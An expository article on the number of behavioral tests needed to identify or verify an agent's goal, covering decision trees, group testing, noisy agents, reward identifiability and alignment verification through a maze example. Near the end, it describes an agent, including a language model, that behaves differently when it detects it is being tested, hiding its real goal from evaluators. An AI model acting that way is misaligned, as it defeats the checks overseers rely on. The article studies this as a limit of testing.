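# How many behavioral tests it takes to identify an agent's goal from a finite list of candidates

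## Candidate goals, tests and what is being counted

Goal identification means inferring an agent's goal from its behavior. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a trained computer program. In the finite version, an evaluator starts with a finite list of goals the agent might have and a set of situations to put it in. The evaluator knows how an agent with each goal would act in each situation, and tries to identify the true goal in as few trials as possible.

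Several fields study this problem under different names. Computer scientists call it the optimal decision tree problem, and Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, list among its applications medical diagnosis and active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples a person should label. Statisticians call it active sequential hypothesis testing. The mathematics changes little between fields, so a theorem about identifying diseases from blood tests usually also applies to identifying goals from behavior, provided its assumptions hold for the agent.

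A candidate goal, called a "hypothesis" in the technical papers, is one of a finite list of objectives the agent might be pursuing. A test, or query, is a situation in which the evaluator places the agent and records its response. The response table lists the predicted response for each pair of candidate goal and test, or the probability of each response if the agent is not fully predictable. *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) describes a test as a way of dividing the list into groups of goals with the same predicted response. Running the test reveals which group contains the true goal. This description allows tests to have more than two possible responses and to require different amounts of resources. When all tests have yes/no responses and require equal resources, the resources needed to identify a goal can be measured by the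 number of tests.

When the agent answers consistently, the evaluator can use each response to eliminate every goal whose table entry for that test disagrees with it. The remaining goals form the surviving set, which learning theorists call the version space. If S is the surviving set before test T and y is the response, the new surviving set is {g in S : r(g, T) = y}, where r(g, T) is the table entry for goal g and test T. The search ends when one goal remains. If two goals had the same entry for every test, no test could separate them, so the basic theory assumes that every pair of goals differs on at least one test.

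### An agent in a maze

Psychologists have used mazes to study how people infer an agent's goal. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a small grid toward one of three marked objects, A, B or C, and asked them partway through which object it was heading for. When a solid wall stood in the way, people rated A and B about equally likely until the dot had passed the wall, because the shortest routes to both went around it. When the wall had a gap and the dot took the same route around, people rated B less likely early on, since an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. The route around the wall helped distinguish A from B only when there was a gap, because only then would the two goals have led to different routes.

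A slightly longer list shows how much the choice of tests matters. Suppose an agent in a maze wants one of seven numbered objects (goals g1 to g7) or wants only to reach the exit (g8). The agent passes a side room. The evaluator decides which objects to put in the room and records whether the agent goes in.

The evaluator has ten tests. Each of the seven detector tests, D1 to D7, puts only the object with the same number in the room, and only an agent that wants that object enters. Each of the three group tests puts four objects in the room, chosen by writing the object numbers in three-digit binary. B1 uses the objects whose first digit is 1 (4, 5, 6 and 7), B2 those whose second digit is 1 (2, 3, 6 and 7), and B3 those whose third digit is 1 (1, 3, 5 and 7). In the response table, 1 means that the agent enters and 0 means that it walks past.

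| Goal | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 | D7 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| g2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| g3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| g4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| g5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| g6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| g7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
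| g8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that wants object 5 enters on B1, which leaves g4, g5, g6 and g7. It walks past on B2, which leaves g4 and g5, and enters on B3, which leaves only g5. The three responses, 1-0-1, are the number 5 in binary. Every goal has its own pattern in the last three columns, with 0-0-0 for the exit, so the same three tests identify any of the eight goals. Each test halves the surviving set. Generalized binary search, the standard rule for picking tests, selects this kind of split.

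Detectors do much worse. If the agent enters one, the evaluator has identified its goal, but each time it walks past, the evaluator rules out only one goal. An agent that wants only the exit walks past every time, and after six detectors the evaluator still cannot tell g8 from the goal of wanting the one object not yet tried, so it needs the seventh. Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* uses the same structure to prove that choosing questions cleverly sometimes gains nothing. In its example, one candidate answers "negative" at every point and the others each answer "positive" at exactly one point, and no procedure can separate them all without asking about every point.

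The list has eight goals in both cases, but group tests reduce the worst case from 7 tests to 3. The gap widens quickly as the list grows. With 1,023 objects and an exit, ten group tests would be enough, while as many as 1,023 detectors could be needed.

The idea of pooling dates from 1943, when the US Army was screening conscripts for syphilis. Robert Dorfman pointed out that the Army could mix many soldiers' blood samples and test the mixture, since a negative result clears everyone in the pool (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019, *Group Testing*). An evaluator may be unable to pool, either because the agent can meet only one object at a time or because the situations come from a fixed collection of recordings.

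### Worst case and average case

An evaluator who chooses each test based on earlier responses follows a decision tree. Each internal node is a test, each branch a response, and each leaf a goal. The number of tests needed to identify a goal is the depth of its leaf. The worst-case count is the depth of the deepest leaf, and the average-case count is the mean depth, weighted by how likely each goal is. Both counts are called query complexity.

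The weights come from a prior, which gives each candidate goal a probability before any testing. Under a uniform prior, each of the eight goals has probability 1/8, and identifying the goal with group tests takes an average of 3 tests. Running the detectors in numerical order takes one test for g1, two for g2, and so on up to seven for g7, and also seven for g8. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7)/8 = 35/8, or 4.375, and by symmetry any other order gives the same average.

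Dasgupta uses a prior only to average query counts, so it need not express anyone's belief. If the prior is badly off, the procedure still finds the right answer, but the quoted average may be far from the number of queries the evaluator needs. The average can also be much lower than the worst case. In Dasgupta's setting of straight lines that divide m points on a circle, some lines take all m labels to identify, but a line drawn uniformly at random from the possible ones takes only on the order of log m labels on average.

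When the prior is uneven, the procedure with the lowest average number of tests can have a higher worst case than necessary. Suppose the evaluator thinks it 50% likely that the agent wants object 3 and gives each of the seven other goals a probability of 1/14. If the evaluator starts with D3, one test is enough half the time, and otherwise the group tests follow. This procedure averages about 2.43 tests, the lowest average that yes/no tests can reach under this prior, but six of the eight goals take four tests, while the group tests alone never take more than three. Using only detectors, starting with D3, averages 2.93 tests, also slightly below three, but can take seven. *Decision Trees for Function Evaluation* (2013) makes the general point that, for some problems, the tree with the lowest expected cost has a far higher worst-case cost than necessary.

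The procedure that starts with D3 takes four tests to identify six of the goals (all but g2 and g3), so an evaluator who can run only three trials with one agent should use the group tests. An evaluator who has hundreds of agents to test and good reason to trust the prior would do better to start with D3.

### Exact identification and error tolerance

The methods so far identify the goal with certainty, but an evaluator can often stop sooner by accepting a small probability δ, the error tolerance, of naming the wrong goal. *Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Gan, Jia and Li, 2021) distinguishes two versions of this tolerance. The stricter version requires the chance of a mistake to be at most δ whichever goal is true, while the looser one requires this only on average over the prior.

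The difference can be large. Suppose the evaluator runs D1 to D6 and, if the agent walks past all six objects, names g8 without running D7. This cuts the worst case from 7 tests to 6 and the uniform average from 4.375 to 4.125. The verdict is wrong only when the agent wants object 7, so the error rate is 100% for g7 but 12.5% averaged over eight equally likely goals. If g7 is the goal the evaluator is most worried about, the average is close to worthless. Anyone who claims to have identified a goal "with 87.5% confidence" therefore needs to say whether that figure is an average over the goals or holds for each one.

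### When responses are random

Elimination is unsafe if an agent sometimes acts inconsistently with its goal, because one such response would permanently rule out the true goal. The evaluator instead uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. The new probability is proportional to the old one times the probability that an agent with that goal would have given the observed response. Baker and colleagues used this rule to model human judgments about the moving dot. Elimination is the special case in which every entry in the table is 0 or 1.

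The simplest kind of randomness is a fixed flip probability, where the agent gives the opposite of the response in the table with some probability below one half. Suppose the flip probability is 10%, the prior is uniform, and the responses to B1, B2 and B3 are again 1-0-1. Goal g5 matches all three responses, so its probability after the tests is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Goals g1, g4 and g7 each miss on one test and have probability 0.081, while g3, g6 and g8 each miss on two and have 0.009. Goal g2 misses on all three and has 0.001. The same three tests gave certainty with a consistent agent, but here they leave a 27% chance that g5 is the wrong answer.

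A fixed flip probability ignores how much the agent has at stake. The Boltzmann model, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, ties randomness to value. The probability of action a is

P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′)),

where Q(a) is the value of the action to an agent with the goal in question and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β sets how closely the agent follows its own interests. As Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it, β = 0 gives fully random behavior, and the agent approaches optimal behavior as β grows without limit.

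In the maze the agent has two actions, so for a given β the probability that it enters a room depends only on the difference in value between entering and walking past. Suppose that entering is worth 3 units more than walking past when the wanted object is in the room, and 1 unit less when it is not, because of the detour. With β = 1, the agent enters 95% of the time in the first case and 27% of the time in the second. With β = 3, it enters rooms without the wanted object only about 5% of the time. With β = 0, it enters half the time whatever is in the room, so the evaluator can learn nothing from any test.

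Pitis derives the formula from a few conditions, mainly that the relative odds of two actions should depend only on the difference in their values and not on what else is available. If there are at least three actions and better actions are always more probable, the formula must be exponential. With only two actions, as in the maze, any increasing function of the difference would meet the conditions, so the Boltzmann curve is a convention there. The condition on relative odds also fails when actions are near duplicates. If the side room had a second, identical door, the formula would make the agent more likely to go in, although nothing it cares about would have changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to an alternative family, random-utility models, in which the agent picks the best action after each action's value has been changed by a small random amount.

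Either kind of randomness can be independent or persistent. Independent noise is random error that the agent draws afresh each time the evaluator runs the test. Persistent noise is random error fixed once for each test, so repeating the test gives the same answer. Jia, Navidi and colleagues (2023) emphasize in *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* that repeating a test can average out independent noise but not persistent noise.

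### Two assumptions

All these counts assume that the true goal is on the list and that the evaluator knows the response table. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) and *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) make both assumptions in their main results, though Nowak also offers a procedure for incomplete lists.

The maze shows how the first can fail. An agent that wants both object 1 and object 2 walks past on B1, enters on B2 for object 2, and enters on B3 for object 1. Its pattern, 0-1-1, is the same as that of g3, so the evaluator would name object 3 and see no sign of the error. A known remedy, used in the SAFFRON pooling scheme that Aldridge and colleagues describe, is to repeat each group test with the complementary set of objects. This doubles the number of tests from three to six. An agent that wants one object enters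 on exactly three of the six, an agent that wants none enters on none, and an agent that wants two or more enters on at least four.

The second assumption covers the noise as well as the goals. For a Boltzmann agent, the evaluator must know β, and Bajgar and colleagues follow the usual practice in the field by assuming this. The assumption also covers quirks unrelated to noise. For example, an agent might want object 7 but avoid rooms with more than one object. It would walk past on all three group tests, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it wants only the exit. D7, the slow test with a single object in the room, would have shown that the agent wants object 7.

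## Deciding what has to be identified

Before choosing any tests, an evaluator has to decide how much to find out about the agent's goal. In the maze, identifying which of the eight goals the agent has takes three group tests. If only object 7 is dangerous and the evaluator just wants to know whether the agent is after it, D7 alone is enough, though it doesn't show which of the other seven goals a harmless agent has. An evaluator can also aim for something in between, by narrowing the list to a set of goals that all predict the same behavior in every available test.

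A yes-or-no question about the agent's goal can take as many tests as identifying the goal. Confirming that the agent is after object 5 takes all three group tests if the evaluator has no others, because g5 differs from g1 only on B1, from g7 only on B2, and from g4 only on B3. Rejecting the agent can take fewer tests, since one wrong response is enough.

### Why different rewards can produce the same behavior

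Most researchers in this area write a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each place or each move. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. An environment consists of the maze's places, the moves and where they lead, but not the rewards. A policy specifies what the agent does in every place. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy. The basic difficulty is that many reward functions fit any given policy.

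Some of the ambiguity comes only from the scale of the rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same number to every place, never changes what an agent does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Rescaling every reward function to run from 0 to 1 removes these duplicates. No experiment can rule out an agent that values all places equally, because such an agent could do anything, including exactly what an agent with a real goal would do.

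When rewards attach to moves instead of places, there is another source of ambiguity. Suppose the agent loses 2 points on entering the side room and gets them back on leaving. Ignoring discounting, every route to the exit has the same total as before, so the agent behaves as if the charge did not exist. The general form, called potential shaping, is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the agent moves from s to s′ by action a, and Φ gives any number to each place. Along a route the added terms cancel, except for −Φ at the starting place, which is the same for every route from there.

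The evaluator can learn more about the reward from an agent that acts somewhat randomly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that a perfectly rational agent's policy is consistent with any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal. A Boltzmann agent's policy rules out all changes except potential shaping and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing their average. How often the agent chooses an action also reflects how strongly it prefers that action. In the maze, doubling the gain from entering from 3 units to 6 raises the Boltzmann agent's rate of entry at β = 1 from 95% to 99.8%, while a perfectly rational agent always enters in both cases. The evaluator must know β to infer the gain from this rate, because an agent with β = 2 and a gain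 of 3 also enters 99.8% of the time.

Recent work has not removed this limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, under this kind of randomness, behavior identifies the reward only up to potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous settings and adds that behavior also does not determine the rewards for events the agent never encounters.

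### Merging goals that predict the same responses

With a finite list, the evaluator can find the ambiguity by comparing rows of the response table. Goals with identical rows are behaviorally equivalent for the available tests. The evaluator merges them into one class, keeps a single row for it and adds up their prior probabilities. If B1 and B2 are the only available tests in the maze, the eight goals collapse into four classes:

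| Class | B1 | B2 | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 or g8 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| g2 or g3 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| g4 or g5 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| g6 or g7 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

Two tests identify the class, but more tests cannot distinguish g4 from g5. Agents with these two goals give the same response to the first test, so the evaluator picks the same second test for both, gets the same response again, and so on. If the agent's responses are random, the rows for g4 and g5 hold the same probabilities, so Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each goal by the same factor after every test, and the odds between them are still even after 2,000 tests.

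Whether this matters depends on what the evaluator wants the answer for. Skalse and colleagues compare two ways of grouping reward functions, by the data they would produce and by the decision they would call for. The data are sufficient if all reward functions that would produce the same data call for the same decision. B1 and B2 are sufficient for finding out whether the agent wants one of objects 4 to 7, but not whether it wants object 7 in particular, because g6 and g7 would produce the same data.

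Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, replace this all-or-nothing criterion with a measure of the damage. They calculate each decision's worst-case loss across the surviving reward functions and choose the decision for which it is smallest. Suppose g4 and g5 survive, locking away an object adds a loss of 1, and leaving the agent's wanted object within reach adds a loss of 10. The worst-case loss is 10 for locking away nothing, 11 for locking away one object, and 2 for locking away both, so the evaluator locks away both. An evaluator who knew the goal would lock away only the wanted object, for a loss of 1. The remaining ambiguity therefore adds a loss of 1, and a further test to resolve it is worth running only if the test itself adds less than 1.

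A new kind of environment can split a merged class. In the example, adding B3 splits all four. Amin and Singh describe an agent that takes the shortest path to location x from everywhere in a maze. It may want only x, or it may also place a smaller value on location y, which lies on some of the shortest paths. Both goals lead to the same policy in this maze. If the agent does value y, it reveals this when the walls are rearranged. In another layout, it chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows how the two rewards compare.

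More data from the same maze would not have helped. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this result for rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as objects collected and steps walked. If a second environment lets the agent trade off features in a way that no pair of routes in the first allows, some wrong reward function fits unlimited feedback from the first environment but fails in the second.

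New environments cannot remove every ambiguity, however. Potential shaping preserves the best policies in all environments with the same discounting, so testing in more mazes with that discounting cannot reveal it. Amin and Singh avoid this problem because their rewards depend only on the place the agent reaches. A learned reward may also be wrong in a new maze. If a door always opens during testing, the reward for finding it locked never affects behavior, so the evaluator may have inferred any number for it, and that number matters in a maze where the door is locked. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on outcomes in this way, a reward function that fits the original environment perfectly may be completely wrong wherever the rules of movement differ.

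### Checking a goal without finding it

An evaluator who wants to know only whether an agent is acceptable can ignore much of this ambiguity. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) were the first to define this as a formal problem, in *Value Alignment Verification*. They compare the solution to a driving test that can pass or fail any driver after a few questions. The tester has a reference reward function, and an agent is acceptable to within ε if, from every starting state, its policy earns at most ε less of this reward than the best possible policy. Exact alignment means ε = 0. The tester looks for the shortest list of questions that keeps both the probability that an unacceptable agent passes and the probability that an acceptable one fails within set limits. These limits must hold for every agent, not just on average.

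Their main results assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it always picks an action with the highest value under its own reward function, and that its reward and the reference are weighted sums of the same known features. In the maze, suppose that entering the side room adds four steps and, when the wanted object is there, one object. The tester's weights are 5 per object and −1 per step, so the agent should enter when the object is there, for a gain of 1, and walk past when it is not, to avoid a loss of 4. Let the agent's own weights be p per object and q per step. It certainly does the right thing if

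p + 4q > 0 and −4q > 0.

The consistent reward set contains every reward function under which the right policy is among the best. In the example, replacing both ">" signs with "≥" gives this set. It includes the weights (4, −1), under which the agent doesn't care whether it enters, and (0, 0), under which it doesn't care about anything. Either agent might walk past the object, so membership in this set is not enough to pass. The stricter aligned reward set contains only reward functions whose best policies are all best under the reference too. The strict inequalities define a region inside the aligned reward set that Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope. An agent with weights (10, −2) passes although its weights differ from the tester's, and one with (3, −1) fails.

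For larger problems, the tester writes one inequality for each combination of a place s, a best action a and a worse action b:

w′·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.

Here w′ is the agent's list of weights, and Φ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in place s and then follows the tester's best policy. Many of these inequalities follow from others, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, removes the redundant ones.

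Passing the test guarantees that an agent is exactly aligned, but some agents that behave acceptably fail it. Suppose the room has two equally good doors, and the agent dislikes one so much that it would give up the object to avoid it. The agent behaves acceptably because it always uses the other door, but it fails the test because it violates the inequality for the door it dislikes.

The number of queries depends on what the agent can report. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of places one action can lead to.

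| What the tester asks for | Queries needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's weights | 1 | 1 |
| The reward at chosen places | at most k | 2 |
| The values of chosen places and actions | at most k(d + 1) | 4 |
| Preferences between pairs of routes | logarithmic in the precision, for random pairs | 2 chosen pairs |

The tester needs more value queries because they have to calculate each reward as the value of an action minus the discounted value of the places it leads to. None of the counts depends directly on the number of candidate goals. But the agent has to report the weights, rewards and values, and the tester has to trust those reports. Preference queries come closest to the behavioral tests in the maze, since a tester can sometimes offer an agent two routes and see which it takes.

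With action queries alone, the tester can only sample what the agent does in a given place, and Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples can verify the exact alignment of an arbitrary agent. An agent that chooses at random between two actions gives ten right answers in a row with probability 1/1,024, and more tests reduce this probability but never to zero. An agent that acts wrongly only 1% of the time is harder to catch, and passes 100 tests with probability 37%. The three-test result for the maze still holds because it assumes that the agent is consistent and that its goal is on the list. A tester who can assume neither has to accept some chance of passing an unacceptable agent.

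### Choosing a short list of actions to test

A tester who cannot reach certainty can still choose informative places to test. One method comes from machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows the answer looks for the fewest examples that would convey it to a learner. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) applies this to rewards with an algorithm called Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT). SCOT starts with the inequalities that define the consistent reward set and removes the redundant ones. It then generates a demonstration of the best policy from each starting place and notes which inequalities each demonstration would reveal. Finally, it repeatedly picks the demonstration that reveals the most uncovered inequalities until all are covered.

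Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with an older method that picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of the set of surviving reward functions. On 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features, SCOT used an average of 17.2 state-action pairs (a place and the right action there), and a learner trained on them chose wrong actions in 0.7% of places. The volume method stopped after 5 to 8 pairs, and its learner chose wrong actions in 19% to 31% of places. One reason is that when two actions are equally good, demonstrating both forces an exact equality between weights. This reduces the surviving set to a flat slice with zero volume, so the method stops even though many reward functions remain.

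Brown, Schneider and colleagues turned the SCOT demonstrations into a test by hiding the actions and asking the agent what it would do in each place. They compared this test with two simpler ways of choosing places. One picks "critical states", where the best action is much better than the average action. The other picks one place for each inequality that remains after removing redundant ones. On random grids, testing critical states took more queries as the grid grew, even when the reward function stayed equally simple. Using one place per inequality kept the tests short but passed more misaligned agents than SCOT, which was almost always right. Tests based on weights or preferences made no mistakes.

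On a small island grid, two preference comparisons are enough to verify any rational agent. The tester's reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water. The agent must prefer reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary cells, and it must prefer ordinary cells to water.

The driving experiment is closer to the case where a person has values but cannot write them down. A simulated person with a hidden reward function answered questions about which of two car trajectories was better. Brown and colleagues then dropped duplicates, questions where the estimated difference in value was smaller than ε, and questions whose answers followed from others. One of the resulting tests kept six of 100 questions and classified the sampled reward functions with 100% accuracy. A reward function counted as correct if it agreed with the hidden one on more than 1,000 questions from the same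 elicitation process, so the result shows that six answers can predict many others, but it doesn't show directly that a car that passes the test drives well.

In a pilot study, the researchers answered the questions themselves, and accuracy was 72% with the best choice of ε. They had tried to balance acceptable and unacceptable reward functions, so guessing would have scored about 50%. They labeled a reward function acceptable if one trajectory that was optimal under it looked reasonable to them. They call this "unjustified" because the same reward function might lead to bad driving elsewhere, so some of the errors may be in the labels rather than the test. The pilot is weak evidence either way about how the method works with real people.

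### Two environments against a logarithmic number

The tests so far have covered one environment. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build any environment, and see the agent's whole policy in each, needs only two to verify alignment across all environments with the same places and the same reference reward. By contrast, Amin and Singh's method for learning an unknown reward function needs a number of environments that grows with log(d/ε), where d is now the number of places and ε is the allowed error in each reward.

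Both methods use gambles. Amin and Singh first pair up the places and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. One environment holds all the pairs and halves the list of candidates for the agent's favorite place, so with d places, finding the favorite takes about log₂ d environments. Finding the least favorite takes about as many again. At every other place, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the favorite or the least favorite. Repeatedly halving the range of possible odds locates the odds at which the agent is indifferent, which give the reward of that place on a scale from 0 to 1. For an error of 0.01, this takes 3 + 3 + 7 = 13 environments with eight places and 27 with 1,024 places.

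Brown and colleagues can skip the search because they already have a reference value for every place. Suppose one place is worth 0.6 and the tester accepts an error of 0.05. In one environment, the gamble leads to the best place with probability 0.55, and the agent should stay where it is. In the other, the probability is 0.65, and the agent should gamble. If the agent does both, its reward for the place is between 0.55 and 0.65. The same two environments check all places at once. The general margin is ε(1 − γ)/2, where ε is the allowed loss in total reward. With γ = 0.9, the total reward is at most 10, and a margin of 0.05 guarantees a loss of at most 1 in any environment.

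Checking whether an agent's reward is close enough to a reference takes fewer tests than identifying the reward, just as checking that a number from 1 to 100 lies between 55 and 65 takes two questions and finding the number takes about seven. But if the agent fails, the tester knows only that its reward is not close enough.

### What the count of two rests on

The count of two refers to whole policies, and a whole policy contains a response for every place. With eight places, six involve a choice, so the tester needs 12 responses. With 1,024 places, the tester needs 2,044. A tester who can only watch the agent move sees one choice per run, because the agent either stays where it is or lands in a place with nothing left to choose. The number of runs, which is the unit used in the maze example, therefore grows in proportion to the number of places. Amin and Singh's count also refers to whole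 policies.

The agent's rationality matters even more. Suppose an agent's reward matches the reference exactly, but the agent follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The eight places, γ and the margin are as above, and all six middle places are worth between 0.05 and 0.95. The agent stays 61% of the time when it should, but gambles only 51% of the time when it should, because delaying the gamble by one step barely reduces its expected return. It gives all 12 right responses about once in 1,100 attempts, compared with once in 4,096 for an agent that flips a coin. The gambles are designed to be close to the agent's point of indifference, where a noisy agent is least reliable. Repeating the tests would help, but the number of repetitions needed would depend on the noise.

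Even with perfect rationality, the proof does not cover an agent that values everything equally. It divides by the difference between the agent's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero in this case. Such an agent may give all the right responses and then do anything elsewhere. Amin and Singh explicitly exclude it from their definition of success.

Both methods also assume that the agent acts on the same reward whether or not it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a language model's behavior can depend on signs of being tested, finite testing can only identify a class of hypotheses that predict the same behavior in tests. In the maze, an agent that wants object 5 but walks past it whenever it notices a camera has the same row as g8 in every recorded test.

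The tester needs the reference reward in advance, with a number for every place. If a person's values are only implicit, somebody has to elicit them first. In the driving experiment, the simulated person gave 100 answers before the six-question test. That is 106 answers to test one agent, but an average of only 6.1 per agent if the same reference is used to test 1,000, so verification is worthwhile mainly when many agents share one reference.

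Few evaluators can build arbitrary gambles into an agent's world. For a fixed collection of environments, Amin and Singh propose choosing the one guaranteed to remove the largest volume of surviving reward functions, whatever the agent does. They prove that this rule comes close to the best guarantee any strategy could give with n environments, if the rule may use more than n by a logarithmic factor. Using several environments can work much better than using one. In their 10×10 mazes, where the most valuable place was worth 10, the best result from a single maze still had an error above 5 for some place.

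Larian and colleagues apply the set-cover method to the same situation. Their algorithm first picks environments that together reveal all the inequalities available in the collection, and then picks the feedback to give in each. They generated 50 mazes of each of two types and kept 10 back to test the learned reward. In plain grids, the learner did as well in the new mazes as an agent with the true reward, and in grids with lava it did almost as well. The algorithm used about 4 to 12 environments on average, depending on the type of maze and feedback. Choosing feedback at random, with the same number of queries, used slightly more environments and produced worse rewards. These figures are for a teacher who knows the true reward and makes no mistakes, so an evaluator who has to discover an unknown goal from the same collection would probably need more environments.

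## Finding the fewest tests that could be enough

An evaluator who needs to identify the exact goal can calculate in advance a lower bound on the number of tests any procedure would need. If this bound exceeds the number of tests the evaluator can run, choosing tests more cleverly will not help. The evaluator has to shorten the list of candidates, build more informative tests or settle for a less specific question. The bound is easiest to calculate for an agent that answers consistently.

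### Counting the possible responses

A series of d yes/no tests can produce at most 2^d different sequences of responses. If two goals produce the same sequence, the evaluator cannot tell which one the agent has. Identifying any one of N goals therefore requires 2^d ≥ N, or

d ≥ log₂ N,

rounded up to a whole number. Eight goals need at least 3 tests, nine need 4, and a million need 20. If each test has r possible responses, the logarithm is to base r, so tests at a junction with four exits could in principle separate eight goals in 2 tests.

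Accepting some errors barely lowers this floor. Two yes/no tests can produce only four sequences of responses, and the evaluator can name only one goal for each, so the verdict is right for at most four of the eight goals. Picking the tests at random doesn't help, because it only averages over procedures with the same limit. In general, naming the right one of N goals with probability at least 1 − δ takes at least log₂ N − log₂(1/(1 − δ)) tests, so allowing a 5% chance of error lowers the floor by 0.07 of a test. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) gives a slightly looser bound of log₂ N − 1 tests for any procedure that is right at least three quarters of the time.

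As long as two goals survive, some test separates them, and running it eliminates at least one. Bshouty and Makhoul (2018), in *On Polynomial time Constructions of Minimum Height Decision Tree*, note that the best strategy therefore needs between log₂ N and N − 1 tests in the worst case. For eight goals, that is between 3 and 7 tests. The maze takes 3 with group tests and 7 with detectors.

### A floor for the average

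If some goals are much likelier than others, the average can be lower than log₂ N. Let p(g) be the prior probability of goal g and d(g) the number of tests a procedure takes to identify it. Now replace the agent with a fair coin. The coin produces the sequence of responses that leads to g with probability q(g) = 2^(−d(g)), and these probabilities add up to at most 1. Since d(g) = log₂(1/q(g)), the average number of tests is Σ p(g)·log₂(1/q(g)). For a given p, this sum is smallest when q equals p, which follows from the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1 with x = q(g)/p(g). So

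average ≥ H = Σ p(g)·log₂(1/p(g)).

H is the entropy of the prior, measured in bits. For eight equally likely goals it is 3, the same as the counting bound.

Suppose instead that the evaluator thinks it 50% likely that the agent wants only the exit (g8), gives each of the seven objects a probability of 1/14, and can put any set of objects in the room. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × log₂ 14, or about 2.40 bits. The evaluator first puts in all seven objects. If the agent walks past, the evaluator knows after one test that its goal is g8. If it enters, the evaluator puts in three of the seven objects and keeps dividing the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. Identifying the goal then takes three tests in total for one of the objects and four for each of the other six. The average number of tests is ½ × 1 + ½ × 27/7, or about 2.43.

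No procedure can do better here. The remaining gap of 0.025 exists because the seven objects are equally likely but cannot be divided into equal halves. The worst case rises from 3 tests to 4, as in the earlier example, where object 3 was the likely goal.

An evaluator who can build a test for every possible division of the list can always keep the average number of tests within one of the entropy. If each goal gets log₂(1/p(g)) tests, rounded up, the coin probabilities add up to at most 1, so a tree with these depths exists. With a limited set of tests, the gap can be much wider. The ten original tests in the maze don't include a room with all seven objects, and their lowest average under the same prior is 3. With detectors alone, it is 5.5. The entropy is 2.40 in every case because it depends only on the prior. A lower bound that reflects the available tests has to be calculated from the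 response table.

### Confirming a goal that someone has guessed

Machine teaching, in which a teacher who already knows the goal chooses the tests, gives a lower bound on how many tests are needed. The bound depends on which tests are available. A teaching set for a goal is a set of tests whose responses rule out every other candidate. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the teaching dimension of a list as the size of the smallest teaching set for the goal that needs the most tests. The tests must identify the goal to anyone who only eliminates candidates inconsistent with the responses, so the teacher can't rely on a private code, such as an agreement that running test 3 first means goal 3.

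Finding the smallest teaching set is the set cover problem, which SCOT also has to solve when it picks demonstrations. Each rival goal is an item to cover, and a test covers a rival if an agent with that goal would respond differently from an agent with the goal being confirmed. With detectors only, D1 covers all seven rivals of g1, so confirming g1 takes 1 test. Each detector covers one rival of g8, so confirming g8 takes 7 tests, and the teaching dimension is 7. Goldman and Kearns prove that the teaching dimension is at most N − 1, and that any list that reaches this maximum contains a goal (g8 in the maze) whose removal lowers the teaching dimension to 1.

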